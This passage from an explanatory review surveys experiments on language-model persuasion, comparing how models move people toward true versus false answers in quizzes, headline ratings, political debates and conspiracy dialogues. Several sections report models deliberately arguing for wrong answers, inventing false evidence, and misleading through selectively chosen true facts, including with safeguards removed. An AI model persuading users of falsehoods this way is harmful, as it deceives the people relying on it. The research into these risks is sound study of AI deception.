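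The hiring task is closer to a factual question the user already knows something about. For example, a user may have seen a sign that morning saying a museum was closed for repairs, while a model gives the museum's usual opening hours and several reasons to expect it to be open. If those reasons persuade the user to doubt the sign, the user is disregarding better evidence. This mistake could be more likely outside an experiment, where nobody tells the user which facts the model lacks. But the user can also tell the model the missing fact and ask again, whereas the hiring participants received advice written without it.

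Agreement rates and test scores also don't separate acceptance of right answers from acceptance of wrong ones, a distinction that matters for factual claims and that Palod and colleagues did measure with exam questions. Nor did either task let people look up the truth, which matters for factual claims too. Fernandes and colleagues propose an experiment in which people can check some answers with a click but not others, to see whether traces help only when checking is possible. With factual claims, that would show whether a trace prompts people to look something up or makes them feel that they don't need to.

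Participants' comments in the factual experiment by Sun and colleagues give some reason to expect the second. Some said the reasoning made them more confident about topics they knew little about, where they were least able to judge it. The researchers avoided specialised subjects when choosing the claims, so obscure facts remain untested.

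## Arguments written to move people towards true or false answers

When a model chooses its own answer, it mostly argues for what its training or reasoning suggests is true, so an experiment can't easily separate how persuasive an argument is from whether its conclusion is true. Researchers can separate the two by having the same model argue for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

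Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, did this with a quiz in which 888 people each answered ten two-option questions, a mix of trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, and the others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, and the rules banned web searches.

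A follow-up used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The table shows the quiz takers' accuracy.

| Persuader | Working alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

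Whether Claude moved people more when it argued for the truth or against it depends on how the effect is measured. It raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued against it. However, people working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so there were more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Claude corrected a net 41% of the wrong answers people would have given alone (12.2 of 29.8) and spoiled 22% of the right ones (15.1 of 70.2). In terms of odds, the two effects were almost equal, since Claude roughly doubled the odds of a right answer when it argued for the truth and halved them when it argued against it.

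Liu and colleagues also report two figures that should be equal but differ. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right one, but their accuracy on those questions was 82.4%. With the higher figure, arguments for right answers would have a larger effect than arguments for wrong ones in percentage points too.

Quiz takers became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. Claude's success at persuading them of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers didn't fall significantly. After people had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, which they could do only if they knew the right one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. People who caught a human persuader in the same way followed later advice about as often as before.

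### Reasons for false headlines

Part of Claude's effect may have come from people learning which answer it favoured. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested what the reasons add. They had 1,192 people rate 20 headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then see an AI's verdict and change their rating if they wished. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong. One group saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and another also saw a reason, which GPT-3 had written by completing a sentence such as "This is FALSE because...".

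Wrong verdicts without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72. Adding deceptive reasons raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The figures for true headlines may be interaction terms in the researchers' regression, in which case belief in them fell by about 1.0 point with the verdict alone and a further 0.4 with the reasons. Most of the effect came from the verdict, but the reasons made it clearly larger.

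Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This doesn't show that deceptive arguments are better, because someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one.

Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when their logic was faulty. The researchers called an explanation logically valid if the verdict had to be correct whenever the explanation was true. One invalid explanation supported the false headline that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour with a different name. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones. If about half the explanations were invalid, valid ones raised belief by roughly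 0.5 points and invalid ones by roughly 0.15. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

A valid argument can still mislead a reader if it has a false premise, though, and even the researchers seem to have missed one. In the trivia set, rather than the headlines, they list "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and an explanation about matte black paint as honest. Flight recorders are actually bright orange, and the explanation they label deceptive is correct about this.

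### More claims, more of them wrong

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used much larger experiments to test what makes a model's arguments persuasive. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. These positions can't be scored as true or false, so the experiments can't compare true conclusions with false ones. But the researchers did check the claims the models made, using a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of them.

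Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling, moral appeals and other strategies did less well. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

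Accuracy suffered as the number of claims grew. Under the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
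| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 29.7% |

By these figures, a typical conversation contained about one inaccurate claim, and a maximally persuasive one contained between six and seven. The maximally persuasive conversation also contained three times as many accurate claims as the typical one, so its errors may not be why it was more persuasive.

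The researchers tested this by telling one model to make up information, which did not make it significantly more persuasive. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of inventing much more. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims added extra persuasive force after controlling for the total number of claims. This is better evidence, and errors therefore seem to be a by-product of making more claims.

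A later experiment supports the idea that volume matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The models' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the models to replies of about 51 words, sent at human speed, they did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI.

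### Dialogues that reduced conspiracy beliefs

The same ability to supply facts can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

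Dialogues with a language model reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people were led to think they were talking to a human (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*). This suggests that the effect does not depend on people deferring to a machine they think is impartial. A separate team found that chatbots also reduced conspiracy beliefs about health, and concluded that they did so despite, not because of, people's awareness that they were talking to an AI (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*).

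In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the dialogues with 1,290 believers, changing one feature at a time to see which mattered.

| Version of the dialogue | Fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
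| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, in which the model argued without evidence, was clearly weaker. The model turned to stories and appeals to empathy, which did little. In a second experiment, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full dialogue and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic.

The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so tone or length may still matter somewhat. Shorter replies worked as well as longer ones, but this conflicts less with the debating experiment than it seems to, because the shorter dialogues still had 588 words and almost 18 factual claims each, far more than a model can fit into a few 51-word replies.

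These dialogues show that many people with firm beliefs respond to evidence. The model argued against the conspiracy theory in every version, so the results don't establish whether the evidence has to be true to persuade them.

### The same model on both sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for it or against it. Average belief started at about 55 out of 100, so it had nearly equal room to rise or fall, unlike in the quiz. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

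| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% and 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% and 4.5% |
| Told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% and 4.0% |

In the first two versions, the model was about equally persuasive on both sides. It made more false claims when promoting a theory, but participants didn't respond as if they could tell. They even rated its arguments for the theory as stronger than other participants rated its arguments against. (An analysis that pools all the paper's experiments reports higher ratings for arguments against, so this result is uncertain.)

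The instruction to be accurate favored true answers partly because it led the model to disobey some instructions to promote a theory. The model didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was meant to, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those. Belief rose by an average of 4.6 points across all the conversations in which the model was meant to promote a theory, so it must have risen by about 8 points in the rest. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model would have argued for either side, arguing against the theory had an advantage of 3.1 points, which was barely statistically significant.

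So a model can mislead people considerably with claims that are mostly true. Someone promoting the theory that NASA faked the moon landings could truthfully say that the flag stands out as if in a wind, and not mention the rod that holds up its top edge. Checking each claim wouldn't expose this argument, because the problem is the missing fact. In other experiments, readers were worse at noticing omissions than contradictions.

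When Costello and colleagues allowed newer models to invent evidence, the results varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, and 41% of its claims were false. Gemini 3 Pro raised it by less, 16.1 points, even though 89% of its claims were false. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

Arguments for the truth did better on some other measures. When the model's safeguards were removed, arguments against a theory moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while arguments for one moved only 7% that far. Arguments against a theory also had a much larger effect on what people were willing to post online. After a model told participants that it had deceived them and corrected its false claims, their belief fell below its starting level, but an ordinary user who reads a false argument gets no such correction.

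Together, the experiments suggest that when readers can't check what they read, evidence and argument can persuade them of true and false answers about equally well. True answers have an advantage when readers know enough to catch errors, or when the model refuses to argue for falsehoods or invent support for them. Even then, selectively chosen true facts can mislead readers.

### When the persuader reasons first

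None of these experiments on people compared the same persuading model with reasoning on and off, and it seems no other experiment has either. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) comes close, because its persuader was the reasoning model o3. In one experiment with human targets, o3 succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 45% for human persuaders. But o3 differs from human persuaders in many ways besides its reasoning trace, so this gap doesn't show that reasoning made it more persuasive.

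Researchers have also varied the reasoning in arguments addressed to models rather than people. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that when a reasoning model's message included its thinking, its success rate at persuading other models rose by an average of 21 points. Meaningless padding or a repeated conclusion could work as well, so the listening models may have responded to length. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models gave in to a user's objection more often when it included more reasoning, even if the reasoning was flawed. People may react differently, since halving the length of the replies in the conspiracy dialogues did not detectably reduce their persuasive effect.

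The claim that reasoning makes a model more persuasive is therefore an inference. Thinking helps models recall facts, and messages with more factual claims persuade people more, so a model that thinks first may well be more persuasive. But thinking might also lead it to drop weak claims and write a shorter message, or to refuse to argue for a falsehood. A direct test would have one model argue for the same assigned answers with thinking on and off, hide the trace from readers, and count how many right and wrong answers they accept.
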